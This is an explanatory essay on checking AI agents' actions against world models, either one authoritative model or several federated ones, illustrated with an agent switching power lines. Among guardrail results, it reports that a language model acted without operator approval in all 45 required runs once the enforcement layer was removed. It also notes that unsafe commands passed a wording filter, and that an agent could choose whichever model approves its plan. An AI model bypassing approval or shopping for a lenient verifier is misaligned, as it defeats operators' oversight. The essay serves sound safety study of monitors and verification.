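# Centralized versus federated world models as the basis for checking AI actions

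## How an AI's action is checked against a model of the world

A world model is a description of an environment that predicts the effects of actions taken in it. The idea predates artificial intelligence. In 1943, the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that people carry a "small-scale model" of reality and test actions on it before they act (Zhang, Wald et al., *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, 2026). Engineers write world models by hand for aircraft controllers, and epidemiologists do the same for outbreaks. Newer models learn from video, sensor recordings and logs of robots' actions and their results. AI researchers mostly use world models to help a system plan. Some proposals for safe AI would also use them to check each action an AI system proposes before it takes effect, and allow it only if the predicted effects are acceptable.

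An AI's action could be checked against a single model, meaning one authoritative world model that serves for every action, or against federated models, meaning several world models that different parties keep and use together under agreed rules. Zhang and colleagues describe an incident commander facing a wildfire who needs to know which roads are passable, which hospitals are reachable and where the power grid will fail next. Separate systems forecast these things, and conditions change faster than analysts can combine the forecasts. One continuously updated model of everything would help, but the people who know the roads are rarely the people who know the grid, and each group is best placed to correct its own forecasts.

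### World model, specification and verifier

The vocabulary comes from a position paper, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which divides the check into three components. The world model predicts an action's effects. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable in the terms of the world model, so it can forbid overloaded power lines only if the model includes lines and loads. The verifier is the procedure that decides whether an action meets the specification according to the world model.

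In the formal version, a world model takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and what the AI system will then observe. A precise model returns a set with one member, while a larger set expresses uncertainty that nobody can assign a probability to. The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that nothing forbidden happens, to each pair of a policy (the rule by which the AI chooses its actions) and a world model. The verifier computes or estimates this number, and the system qualifies as "guaranteed safe" if the result falls in a permitted range. Under this definition, the verifier evaluates a whole policy, possibly before deployment. Dalrymple and colleagues also include verification at run time, which checks a single proposed action in a single state.

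Their definition allows "a (single, set of, or distribution of)" world models, so it does not require a single authoritative model. With a set, a cautious verifier passes an action only if it is acceptable under every model. With a distribution, the verifier can weight the models by credibility and bound the overall probability of harm. Both methods address uncertainty about how the world works, but a single institution could still keep all the models. The definition does not specify who keeps them or who has the right to correct them.

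A world model used to check actions also has to reason about what would happen if someone deliberately changed the conditions. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, distinguishes this from predicting what is likely to happen. Suppose a utility has mostly switched power lines off on mild nights, when demand is low. A model that has learned only the pattern in those records will associate switched-off lines with a network running normally, so it will also predict no trouble if lines are switched off on a hot afternoon.

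### An agent proposes to switch off a line

Suppose an AI agent runs a regional electricity network. This goes beyond current practice. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reports that utilities use AI to prioritize maintenance and forecast demand, and that outputs nobody can audit hold back wider use. But development is heading that way. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Energy Department's Genesis Mission funds AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time.

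A repair crew wants to work on a high-voltage line between two substations, and the agent proposes to switch the line off at two o'clock. This would immediately shift the line's power to other lines, in proportions determined by physics, and could overload any of them. The agent does not control the switches directly, so it submits the command "open line 12" for checking.

The world model takes the current state of the network and the proposed command, and computes the flows that would follow. It might predict, for example, that the load on the most heavily affected neighbouring line would rise from 70% to 92% of its rating, the most power the line can safely carry. The verifier then compares the prediction with the specification. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), a tutorial, uses limits that could serve as the specification: no line above 100% of its rating, and voltages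 between 95% and 105% of their nominal value. A stricter specification could also require the network to survive the loss of any one further element. *GridMind* (2025), a system of AI agents for grid analysis, tests that kind of resilience by simulating the outage of each transmission element in turn. If the prediction stays within every limit, the line is switched off.

If it does not, the verifier blocks the command, and the agent may try again. In an example from *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, disconnecting one line pushed the voltage at two points of the network to 107% and 109% of nominal. The agent lowered the output settings of generators, ran the revised plan through the same power-flow calculation as the original, and found no violations.

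*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents the whole checking loop as a short program. A policy proposes an action, the world model predicts ten steps ahead, and the verifier scores the risk. If there is a definite violation, the program substitutes a safe action. If the score is uncertain, it refers the proposal to a person. Otherwise, the proposed action goes ahead. The program logs both the proposed action and the executed one.

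In electricity supply, the law may require an AI to refer actions to a human. Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, note that the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include safety components in the management of electricity supply. Control rooms already leave switching decisions to certified operators. Their prototype works on a digital twin of the Greek transmission network, meaning a model of one particular asset that is kept in step with it. An operator must approve any action with side effects. When the researchers removed the layer that enforces this rule, the same language model acted without approval in all 45 runs where approval was required.

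*Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) explains an advantage of separating prediction from enforcement, as these designs do. The world model outputs the predicted consequences, the uncertainty and any unresolved premises, and a separate filter accepts, modifies or rejects the action. A region could then replace its network model without having to decide again how much risk is tolerable.

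### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of building a world model by how much safety each would give if it succeeded:

- Level 0: no world model. Assumptions about the world sit implicitly in the training data and the design.
- Level 1: a trained black-box simulator.
- Level 2: a machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people can test by checking whether it gives enough credence to models that humans have made.
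- Level 3: one or more probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited.
- Level 4: models of real phenomena with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physics.
- Level 5: no world model, because the proof covers every possible world.

Existing guardrails that predict consequences with a language model, such as *SafePred* (2026), belong near the bottom of this scale, and network equations that engineers write by hand belong much higher. Dalrymple and colleagues expect one system to mix levels, with stronger models for its own engineering and weaker ones for its dealings with people. In the line example, the flows through the wires follow well-understood equations, but the reaction of several thousand households to a voltage dip does not. A single model may therefore consist of parts that different specialists wrote to different standards, and a verdict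 that depends on all of them is no more reliable than the least reliable part.

### What a proof is worth

A verifier can prove that an action is safe according to the model, but not that the model is right. Dalrymple and colleagues bound the effect of model errors in a simple case. If the specification covers n steps and the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a policy that provably meets the specification according to the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

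The proof holds in the real world as long as the model has been right at every step so far. If the model has made no earlier errors, the chance that it is right at the next step is at least 1 − ε, so the chance that it is right at all n steps is at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, this bound is about 90% at 100 steps and about 37% at 1,000. An agent that acts every five minutes reaches 1,000 steps in three and a half days. Keeping the bound at 99% over that period would require an ε of about 0.00001, a hundred times smaller.

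The bound is a lower limit, and many model errors do no harm. But ε has to hold for the actions the agent actually proposes, which are not a random sample. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, note that optimization can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. An agent searching for the cheapest acceptable plan will tend to find cheap plans that the model wrongly rates as acceptable, so an error rate measured on routine operations may be far too low. There is also no good way to measure the error rate for learned models. Zhang and colleagues find that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for judging a world model in safety-critical use.

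Shorter horizons help somewhat. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited period, after which it needs fresh verification or moves to a safe mode, and monitoring it meanwhile for signs that the model is inaccurate. New measurements correct the model's starting point each time, but they don't correct a line rating that someone entered wrongly ten years ago unless somebody compares it with the actual line. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) notes that even a verified robot program may do harm if its sensors give wrong readings or an action has effects that the model did not predict.

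The experiment closest to the running example is *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026), which places a gate between an AI agent and a small standard test network with 14 nodes and 20 lines. The gate first confirms that a command is well formed. It then computes the resulting power flows and releases the command only if the network stays connected, every line and generator stays within its limits, and customer disconnections stay within a set limit. Otherwise the gate withholds the command, lists the limits it would have broken, and refers the case to a human operator or a separately certified controller. Rafy tested the gate with a random source of proposals, tuned to imitate an agent under attack, rather than a real language model. The source produced 421 unsafe commands in 500 trials, and the gate released none of them.

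That perfect score mainly shows that the program worked as written, because Rafy used the gate's network model to decide which commands counted as unsafe. Trials in which the gate's model differed from the simulated reality were more informative.

| Size of the error | Unsafe actions released when measured loads are off by up to this much | Unsafe actions released when real line ratings are this much lower than modelled |
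|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 1.94% | 10.24% |
| 10% | 4.02% | 16.85% |
| 20% | 5.63% | 30.09% |

Errors in the measured loads partly cancel out because some are too high and others too low, but ratings that are all too generous bias every verdict in the same direction. In the running example, a line predicted to run at 92% of its rating would actually run at 115% if the true rating were a fifth lower, and the verifier could not detect the error. The network in these trials is tiny and its ratings are synthetic, so the 30% figure can't be applied to a real grid. The difference between the two columns should still matter more widely, because a shared error in one direction is worse than independent errors in different directions, and whether a check uses one model or several affects which kind it has.

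### False passes and false blocks

A false pass is a harmful action that the check allows, and a false block is a harmless action that it stops. The released unsafe commands in the table are false passes.

Either error is easy to eliminate on its own. *Look Before You Leap* (2026), a paper on checking software agents' commands, observes that a verifier that refuses every action is safe but useless, while one that admits every action prevents nothing. Someone has to choose a threshold between these extremes, and the paper's rule is to admit as many correct actions as possible while meeting a minimum level of safety. For the grid, the obvious adjustment is a safety margin. If the verifier treats every line as 20% weaker than its listed rating, it catches overloads that generous ratings would hide, but it also blocks harmless switching where the listed rating was correct. Rafy recorded no false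 blocks at any error level, but the gate in those trials applied no margin.

Doing nothing when in doubt works as a rule only where doing nothing is safe, so a false block can be dangerous. If a power line has to be switched off because it is sagging into dry trees, blocking the command leaves the hazard in place. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a self-driving car also cannot be safely disabled mid-drive, and they call for a trustworthy backup system that can bring things to a safe state.

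A single accuracy figure doesn't show how often a check makes each kind of error. If one proposal in a hundred is harmful, a check that passes everything is right 99% of the time but misses every harm. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder form of this problem in language models that predict risks for AI agents. At longer horizons, the models' overall accuracy could hold fairly steady while the share of real risks they caught fell sharply.

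A model can also abstain, giving no answer when a question falls outside its scope, the conditions under which the model holds. Abstention is useful only if the rules specify what happens next. In *Look Before You Leap*, a check that cannot judge a command lets it through, which avoids a false block when the command is valid. If the same default were applied to a high-voltage line, each abstention could be a false pass. Sending abstentions to a person is safer, as long as there are few enough for the person to read.

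### Who answers for the line

A single model has one maintainer, the party responsible for keeping it correct and current. Suppose the maintainer is the national grid operator. Its model covers the whole network, and the model's prediction determines whether line 12 is switched off. Engineers in the region may know that one of the ratings is out of date, but this affects the verdict only after the operator updates the model.

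A routed check sends the question to the one local model responsible for that part of the world. A directory shows that line 12 belongs to the regional operator, so only that operator's model is used to determine the answer. The answer comes from the people closest to the equipment, but it accounts for the neighbouring region only as far as the operator has modelled it.

In a joined simulation, local models run together and exchange data so that they act as one model. The regional operator's model calculates how much power the outage would push across the border. The neighbour's model uses that figure to calculate the voltage on its side and sends the result back, and the exchange repeats until the numbers settle. The models' interface consists of the quantities and assumptions through which they affect each other. No single party can be accountable for the prediction, because the models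 produce it together.

A merged model is a single model trained on the experience of many parties, each of which keeps its own raw records. Fifty utilities might each train a copy on their own switching history and send only the resulting adjustments to a coordinator, who combines them. The agent then queries one model about line 12, much as it would query the national operator's. But nobody has seen all the evidence behind the merged model, so a strange result is harder to trace to its cause.

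A panel is a set of models that each check the same action, with a rule for combining their results. The regional operator, its neighbour and the regulator could each run a model of the outage without exchanging data. If two models pass the command and one blocks it, the line is switched off under majority rule but stays on if the rule requires unanimity. Requiring unanimity wrongly passes fewer commands but wrongly blocks more, and the chosen rule applies to every future case.

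### Consistency, manipulation and coverage

Three tests can be used to compare these arrangements. The first is consistency, which requires that checks that bear on each other rest on compatible accounts of the world. Suppose a second agent, in the neighbouring region, proposes to switch off line 40 at two o'clock, the same time as the first agent's outage. Each outage is harmless alone, but together they overload a third line. Two routed checks would pass both proposals, while a single model would detect the problem if it received them together. Models can also represent the same object differently, such as the limit on a line that crosses a border. A mismatch of this kind contributed to the European grid failure of 2006. Inconsistency can also arise within one organization. Zou warns that planning components, simulators, runtime monitors and safety cases may each encode a different reading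 of uncertainty or acceptable risk.

Resistance to manipulation concerns how much someone would have to corrupt to get a harmful action approved or a harmless one blocked. Checking an action's consequences keeps attackers from getting it approved through wording alone. In Rafy's trials, a filter that looked for suspicious wording passed 210 of the 421 unsafe commands, whereas the network calculation gave the same result regardless of the attacker's phrasing. The calculation still depends on everything Rafy lists as having to be trusted, namely the gate, the estimate of the network's current state, the network model, the limits, and the controls on who can reach the switches. A single model concentrates that trust in one place, which can be strongly guarded, but one successful intrusion there affects every check. Federation spreads the trust over parties with uneven defences, some of whom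 may profit from a particular result.

Coverage is the extent to which some model in the arrangement predicts the effects that matter. Dalrymple and colleagues say the world model should include all potential future effects that are relevant to the specification, and should err on the side of caution. Rafy's model leaves out voltage limits, cascading failures and sequences of several commands. Better equations could add these, but the model would still miss that line 12 feeds a hospital whose backup generator is under repair, because a network model represents the hospital only as a few megawatts of demand. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* points out that well-calibrated probabilities cannot make up for a missing variable, so a careful statement of uncertainty would not help either. Somebody at the hospital knows about the generator, but the check will take it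 into account only if there is a way to add that person's knowledge to one of the models.

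## One authoritative model for every check

Two proposals for a single model differ in how specialist knowledge, such as what the hospital staff know about their generator, would get into it. In the first, people and AI systems write an explicit model together, and people review each part of it. In the second, developers train one predictor on a very large body of evidence and use it to estimate how likely an action is to cause harm.

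### A model that people can read

David Dalrymple, the lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed the first approach in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, written under the name davidad. In March 2024 Dalrymple added a note saying that Safeguarded AI, a UK research programme, had made this early draft largely outdated. The draft still gives a fairly concrete picture of how people would build and maintain one model.

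The Open Agency Architecture separates planning and real-time action from learning a world model and learning what people want. The draft's example is MuZero, a game-playing program that plans with a learned model. However, MuZero's model was not trained to be understandable, and the architecture depends on people understanding its world model.

That dependence is what davidad calls the Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis. It holds that a world model can capture enough of the critical dynamics, accurately enough, to end the period of acute risk from AI, and that a group of people can fully understand the same model. The group would understand it the way people understand existing science, which no one person grasps as a whole. Power-flow equations meet both requirements. Models of a city's reaction to a blackout may not, because the ones people can understand leave a lot out, and nobody might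 be able to understand one that predicted well.

In the draft, davidad supports the hypothesis mostly by saying it is much more plausible than extracting hidden knowledge from a system trained end to end, which doesn't show that it is true. davidad also expects that if any of the plan's hypotheses fails, people will notice before deployment. This is convincing for the hypothesis that computers will be able to verify policies against the model, because if it fails, no proof appears. It is less convincing for scientific sufficiency, since a proof may go through precisely because the model omits a mechanism.

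AI services called modellers would write most of the formal model. They turn data into candidate pieces, which people review much as programmers review code. Some of these services look for weak points by searching for sequences of events that the current model allows but that a person would find very surprising. In the grid example, such a service might produce a sequence in which line 12 goes off, a neighbouring line trips, and the hospital carries on as normal for six hours. An engineer from the hospital would see that something was missing, but one from the grid operator probably would not, so the audit depends on choosing the right people to review the output.

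A version-control system, like those programmers use for software, records each edit to the model, who has reviewed it, where people defer to someone else's judgement, and where they have agreed to disagree. A second system does the same for people's preferences and must be updated to reflect changes in the first. For example, if version 1 of the model counts the hospital as part of a district's demand and version 2 represents it separately, a rule that limits disconnections per district needs rewriting before it protects the hospital. Each approval also needs a version number, since an action that passed under version 1 may fail under version 2.

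davidad expresses uncertainty with credal sets, which are convex sets of probability distributions. "Convex" means that if two distributions belong to the set, every blend of them does too. Suppose engineers agree that opening line 12 has a 2% chance of cutting the hospital's supply, but put the chance that its backup then fails anywhere from 1% to 5%. The chance that the hospital loses power is then between 0.02% and 0.1%. If the specification allows at most 0.08%, a model that used only the midpoint of 3% would pass the action at 0.06%. A check against the whole set blocks it, because 0.1% is too high. When a convex set has finitely many corners, the verifier needs to examine only those to find the worst case, because the probability of harm changes linearly as one distribution blends into another and so peaks at a corner.

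The sets have to be wide enough to catch bad plans without also blocking nearly everything else. One commenter on the draft describes the hope that some member of the set will reveal any scheme a hostile AI might try, while enough useful policies still pass under every member. The commenter thought that much of the plan's difficulty lay here, and that if the idea works, a small toy example should be able to show it. By the commenter's account, davidad agreed and intended to produce one. Until someone does, it is hard to tell whether a set can meet both requirements.

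Even this plan is only partly centralized. It uses a single model of how the world works, but a large ensemble of estimators measures the world's current state. The system combines their outputs, partly to make it harder for the estimators to collude.

### A predictor trained to estimate harm

LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, calls the second approach Scientist AI. Yoshua Bengio launched the organization in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026), which said researchers were still building the system. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents Scientist AI as a guardrail for the most advanced AI systems. It would analyse their actions, responses and history, and block whatever it predicted to be too harmful.

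The central component, the Predictor, takes a statement in ordinary language and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" gets a probability of 0.05. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the formal account. Training pushes the Predictor towards a Bayesian posterior. In principle, the calculation starts with a broad prior over possible causal models of the world, adjusts each one's weight according to how well it explains a fixed dataset, and uses the weighted models to calculate the statement's probability. Nobody can compute this exactly for a model of everything, so the Predictor approximates it.

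The dataset distinguishes facts from claims. Direct measurements, proven results and the outputs of executed code enter as facts. Everything else enters as a record of what a source said and when. If a maintenance log lists the hospital's generator as working, the dataset records that log entry as a fact, but whether the generator works remains uncertain, with a probability attached. This is a sensible precaution for a model that is supposed to hold one authoritative set of facts, because recording a supplier's assurance doesn't make it true. Bengio and colleagues specify what this sorting must achieve but do not supply an algorithm for it.

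A second component, the Explainer, proposes intermediate statements that bear on a question, such as "the generator passed its last test". The Predictor assigns probabilities to these, and the system averages over several sets of these statements to get its answer. An auditor can read the statements, but they are a weaker basis for an audit than davidad's model, which people can inspect before anyone queries it. Some of what the network has learned may also never appear in the statements.

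Training must also be "consequence-invariant", meaning that no training signal may depend on what the predictions cause once people use them. LawZero illustrates the danger with a footballer who predicts that his own team will lose and then throws the match. To rule out such incentives, each version of the Predictor learns from a fixed dataset. Later observations, including the effects of its own answers, can be added only to the dataset for a later training run. News that arrives between versions, such as this morning's generator failure, must be included as context with the question.

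When someone asks a question, the surrounding software compares the predicted probability of a designated harm if it releases the answer with the probability if it withholds it. It converts each probability p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds by at least a threshold amount. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a certain procedure would yield at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would and a 30% chance that releasing this figure leads to harm, and the system gives no answer. If the chance of harm without an answer were 1%, releasing the figure would raise the log-odds from −4.6 to −0.85, an increase of about 3.7.

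This scale measures relative change in the odds. With a threshold of 1, the rule would therefore block an answer that raised the risk from one in a million to four in a million (an increase of about 1.4) but release one that raised it from 20% to 30% (an increase of about 0.5). The designers can reduce the first problem by treating all probabilities below some floor as equal, but they would need an additional limit on absolute risk to address the second.

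The rule also works only if withholding an answer is the cautious choice, which it isn't in cases like the line sagging into dry trees. Bengio and colleagues leave the threshold for such cases to a separate analysis.

### What the proof assumes

The main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that raises the log-odds of the designated harm by more than a set limit over its whole deployment, even with the guardrail in place. It groups all possible Predictors into bands by their distance from the posterior. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the network's settings are random, and let C be the largest factor by which training multiplies the dangerous share of any band. After training, the dangerous share of every band is at most C × R, and so is the overall probability, because it is a weighted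 average over the bands. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the bound would be one in a million.

The algebra takes a few lines, and the assumptions carry the argument:

- Training multiplies the dangerous share of each band by no more than a finite factor C, and never reaches a Predictor that had no chance of arising at the start. The theorem formally requires only this.
- R is small. Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm takes many coordinated errors, and that few of the ways to be wrong are coordinated.
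- The training objective has its minimum only at the posterior, gives real weight to questions about harm, and contains no reward for downstream effects. This is the main reason for expecting C to be small.
- The prior and the dataset are neutral, so nobody has chosen the data in order to steer an honest predictor towards harm.
- The posterior itself is safe enough behind the guardrail. Many answers that are acceptable one at a time could add up to an unacceptable risk, so the designers must check the whole deployment.

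A separate argument for accuracy assumes that some model in the prior is correct, that the data contain enough information about it, and that past causal laws will continue to hold. It also assumes that statements worded as fact keep their intended meaning on subjects where almost all the data are people's claims.

Nobody can currently compute C or R. Bengio and colleagues propose searching for dangerous Predictors within narrow bands. Such a search could refute the claim that R is small but could not establish it. To convey the scale, they imagine a mental-health chatbot that can cause the designated harm only if the guardrail errs on 100 critical turns with each of 100 users. If each error had a 1% probability and the errors were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that the theorem does not assume independence. Independence would be a poor assumption for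 a single model, because one overstated line rating can produce thousands of errors in the same direction.

The theorem would not classify that error as dangerous. It measures harm by the posterior's own estimate, so if the records overstate the ratings, the posterior will underestimate overloads and the definition of danger will be wrong in the same way. The result concerns hidden goals arising in the Predictor. LawZero says it does not cover honest one-off mistakes, deliberate misuse or larger agentic systems built around the Predictor. It also applies to one Predictor at a time, and whether the guarantee holds when several interact is a question for future work.

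### Learned predictors as guardrails today

Researchers have already built much simpler predictors and tested them on software agents. *SafePred* guards agents that operate a computer through its screen. A language model turns safety documents into a list of policies. For each proposed action, a language model predicts the immediate change on the screen and the longer-term effect on the task, and lists the policies the action would violate. If the resulting risk score is too high, the agent receives an explanation, revises its plan and tries again. The motivating example is an agent that changes a computer's main Python installation to get one project running and breaks other programs that depend on it.

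In its developers' tests, SafePred raised the share of tasks that complied with policy, as judged by a language model, from 87.0% to 99.0% on one benchmark, OS-Harm, and from 54.8% to 97.6% on another, WASP. Task success also rose, from 22% to 35% on OS-Harm and from 63.1% to 97.6% on WASP. When judging whether a single recorded step was safe, SafePred was right 90.6% of the time, compared with 89.5% for the best guardrail that did not predict consequences. Much of the gain on whole tasks may therefore come from the advice and replanning that follow a prediction.

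*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) retested SafePred on four other benchmarks alongside its own design. The DreamGuard system keeps a compact numerical summary of the agent's actions so far and predicts how the proposed action would change it, without writing out the prediction in words. It then derives one score for immediate hazard and another for risk that builds up over several steps. It smooths the second score over time in two ways and combines the results so that any one strong signal can raise the total. Ignoring the calibrated weights, scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3 would combine to 1 − (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7), or about 0.61. The system allows, holds or blocks the action at thresholds set on runs known to be safe.

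| Benchmark | SafePred: unsafe runs caught | SafePred: safe runs flagged | DreamGuard: unsafe runs caught | DreamGuard: safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 37.0% | 44.4% | 96.3% | 3.7% |
| AgentDojo | 33.5% | 5.1% | 76.9% | 29.4% |
| Agent Security Bench | 37.5% | 1.2% | 74.2% | 13.6% |
| ASSE-Security | 14.7% | 30.8% | 77.2% | 9.8% |

SafePred's figures here look far worse than its developers' own, partly because the measures differ. The developers counted tasks that stayed within policy, many of which would have done so without a guardrail, while Lin and colleagues counted unsafe runs that the guardrail caught. Lin and colleagues were also testing a competitor to their own system, DreamGuard. But DreamGuard's results also depend on the test. It was trained and calibrated on SafetyDrift alone, and its false-alarm rate was eight times as high on AgentDojo as on SafetyDrift.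 The SafetyDrift percentages are all multiples of 1/27, which suggests a small test set.

Speed matters if every action must pass through one model. DreamGuard took 25 milliseconds per check on average, while SafePred took between 7 and 19 seconds. When Lin and colleagues connected DreamGuard to a working agent, it achieved a safety rate of about 73% and preserved about 90% of the agent's usefulness. That may be worth having as one layer of protection, but DreamGuard lets through too many unsafe actions to be the sole authority over a power grid.

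Zhao and colleagues asked whether giving predictions more influence makes agents safer. They ran four agents under three conditions: without predictions, with predictions the agent could choose to consult, and with predictions that could block an action. One set of tasks involved digital office work, scored from 0 to 100 for keeping within permitted tools, resources and information flows. The other involved simulated household chores, scored by the percentage of runs confirmed as both successful and safe.

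| Agent | Office work: none / optional / binding | Household: none / optional / binding |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 23.0 / 24.2 / 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 20.4 / 20.0 / 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 28.3 / 28.9 / 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 27.5 / 22.0 / 26.0 |

Binding checks improved safety in the office for all four agents, while optional ones made two of them slightly worse. In the household, binding checks helped one agent and lowered the score of the other three. With binding checks, the agents used about six times as many tokens (the units of text a language model processes) in the office as they did without checks, and three times as many in the household.

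The researchers then corrupted the predictions. Inverting them raised the Qwen agent's office safety score from 85.1 to 90.1 but cut its task-completion score from 82.4 to 13.7. Safety rose because nearly everything was obstructed, so the higher score is not evidence of a good world model. In another trial, the researchers replaced the prediction with the observed result of running the action in an isolated copy of the environment. The safety score was 84.7, no better than with ordinary predictions. More accurate predictions of the next step would apparently not have helped this agent much, because its remaining violations came from what it did afterwards.

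### One set of facts

These results concern the quality of particular predictors. The case for a single model is organizational, because everyone reasons from the same facts, one thorough audit covers every check, and one maintainer answers for mistakes. *Semantic Modeling for World-Centered Architectures* (2026) makes a related argument for a shared, explicit world.

A shared model prevents some errors, since two regions that use it cannot disagree about the rating of the line between them. But a check based on that model will still pass the outages of lines 12 and 40 if it evaluates each one separately, with the rest of the network intact. The check also needs a record of what it has already approved. Bengio and colleagues suggest something similar for their guardrail, a running risk budget that each release draws on.

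The US Environmental Protection Agency has long used a common model. Its *Guideline on Air Quality Models*, most recently revised in 2024, names preferred models for predicting whether a new factory or power station would push air pollution over legal limits. For distances up to about 50 kilometres, the usual choice is AERMOD. The applicant supplies the emissions, the local weather and the terrain, and a full analysis must also include nearby sources and background pollution. The agency says it wants consistency, so that regulators and the public have a common basis for estimating pollution, though not at the expense of accuracy.

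The agency accepts an alternative model if its results are within 2% of the preferred model's, if it matches measured air quality better than the preferred model in the case at hand, or if no preferred model is suitable. In the last case, the applicant must show, among other things, that the alternative has passed scientific peer review and is not biased in a way that matters for the decision. A regional office of the agency must approve the alternative, with the agreement of a central clearinghouse, and the public can comment.

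The Guideline has described errors of 10 to 40% in the highest predicted concentrations as typical, and predictions for a particular place and hour as much less reliable. A model can evidently be authoritative without being very accurate, if people know roughly how wrong it is and can challenge it. The procedure is slow, though. A permit can wait months while people argue about models, but an agent switching power lines could not, so it would need exceptions that experts had approved beforehand.

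### One audit and one maintainer

One model can be audited more deeply than fifty on the same budget. But the audit still finds only the errors that somebody thinks to look for, and any error it misses affects every user at once. A missed error had this effect in British air traffic control on 28 August 2023. The Civil Aviation Authority commissioned an independent review, which published its final report in 2024.

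The system that failed extracts the UK part of each route from the flight plans that airlines file, so that controllers know what to expect. It does not check AI actions. That morning it received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The route included two waypoints both abbreviated DVL, one at Devils Lake in North Dakota and the other at Deauville in France. The program looked for the point where the flight would leave UK airspace, but the airline's original plan did not list it. The program then searched for the next point on the route, Deauville, and matched its name to the waypoint in North Dakota. This put the exit before the entry, so the program could not extract a valid route.

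The designers had programmed the system to stop rather than risk passing corrupt data to controllers. The backup took over, received the same plan, ran the same software and stopped as well. The whole sequence took less than 20 seconds. A second copy can take over when a computer breaks, but it repeats any mistaken assumption that both copies share. The system had processed more than 15 million flight plans since 2018 without meeting this combination, so its record of success was little evidence of how it would handle it.

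In the terms used for AI checks, this was a false block on a national scale. Staff had to enter flight plans by hand, far more slowly, and the disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers. NATS, the company that runs UK air traffic control, was clearly responsible for the system but lacked the knowledge needed to repair it. Its on-call engineer was working remotely and took about an hour and a half to reach the site for a full restart, which did not solve the problem. NATS did not ask the manufacturer, which had the necessary knowledge, for help until more than four hours after the failure.

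A single maintainer therefore has to answer for the whole model and be able to reach, at any hour, the people who understand each part of it. The software also needs to confine a failure to the input that caused it. If it had set aside the one plan it could not interpret and processed the rest, staff would have had only one route to enter by hand.

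## Many local models kept by the people who know each domain

NATS lost hours before it asked the people who understood its software. A routed check involves such people from the start, because each question goes to a model they maintain. This only helps if the question reaches the right model, which requires a directory and a clear statement of what each model covers.

### Finding the responsible model

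Suppose line 12 is off while a crew works on it, and a neighbouring line has reached 92% of its rating. The agent proposes to switch line 12 back on at three o'clock. A directory based on who owns each line would send this proposal to the regional operator.

But the command may affect people and equipment that the operator does not model, and a directory cannot identify them without some prediction of what the command will affect. For each line, the directory could list everyone whom switching it might affect, such as the repair contractor and the hospital. Somebody has to write this list in advance and keep it current, so even a routed check contains a small central model of who depends on what.

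Each local model also has to declare its scope in a form that a program can compare with the question. Work on Cyc, a database of everyday common sense that Douglas Lenat's group began building in 1984, suggests what to declare. *The Dimensions of Context-Space* (Lenat, 1998) lists twelve dimensions along which a statement's setting can vary, including time, place, topic, level of detail and justification. The operator might declare that its model covers currents and voltages on the region's high-voltage lines, this week, at the level of whole substations, with every line except line 12 in service. If another line trips, the last condition fails and the model should abstain. The directory therefore has to test the declared conditions against live data for every question.

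Sometimes two models cover the same question. If they are alternatives, such as two models of the same power flows, the directory might select the one with the narrower scope, the one with the better record, or the one that a regulator has designated. The agent should not choose, since it could pick whichever model approves its plan. Two models may also cover the same command because it has two kinds of effect. The command should then need approval from both, since using only one model would miss one kind of effect.

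### Safe in one context, harmful in another

The operator's model predicts that switching on line 12 would reduce the load on the neighbouring line from 92% to 70% of its rating and break no limit. The repair contractor's model, which tracks who is working where, predicts that it would kill two people. Both are right about the things they describe. But a database that recorded the command as both safe and not safe would contain a contradiction, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, including that every command is safe.

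One solution is to make truth relative to a context. *What is Local Models Semantics?* (Ghidini and Giunchiglia, 2002) explains a logic built on two principles. Under locality, reasoning within each context uses only that context's own language and list of possible situations. Under compatibility, a further list states which situations from different contexts can occur together.

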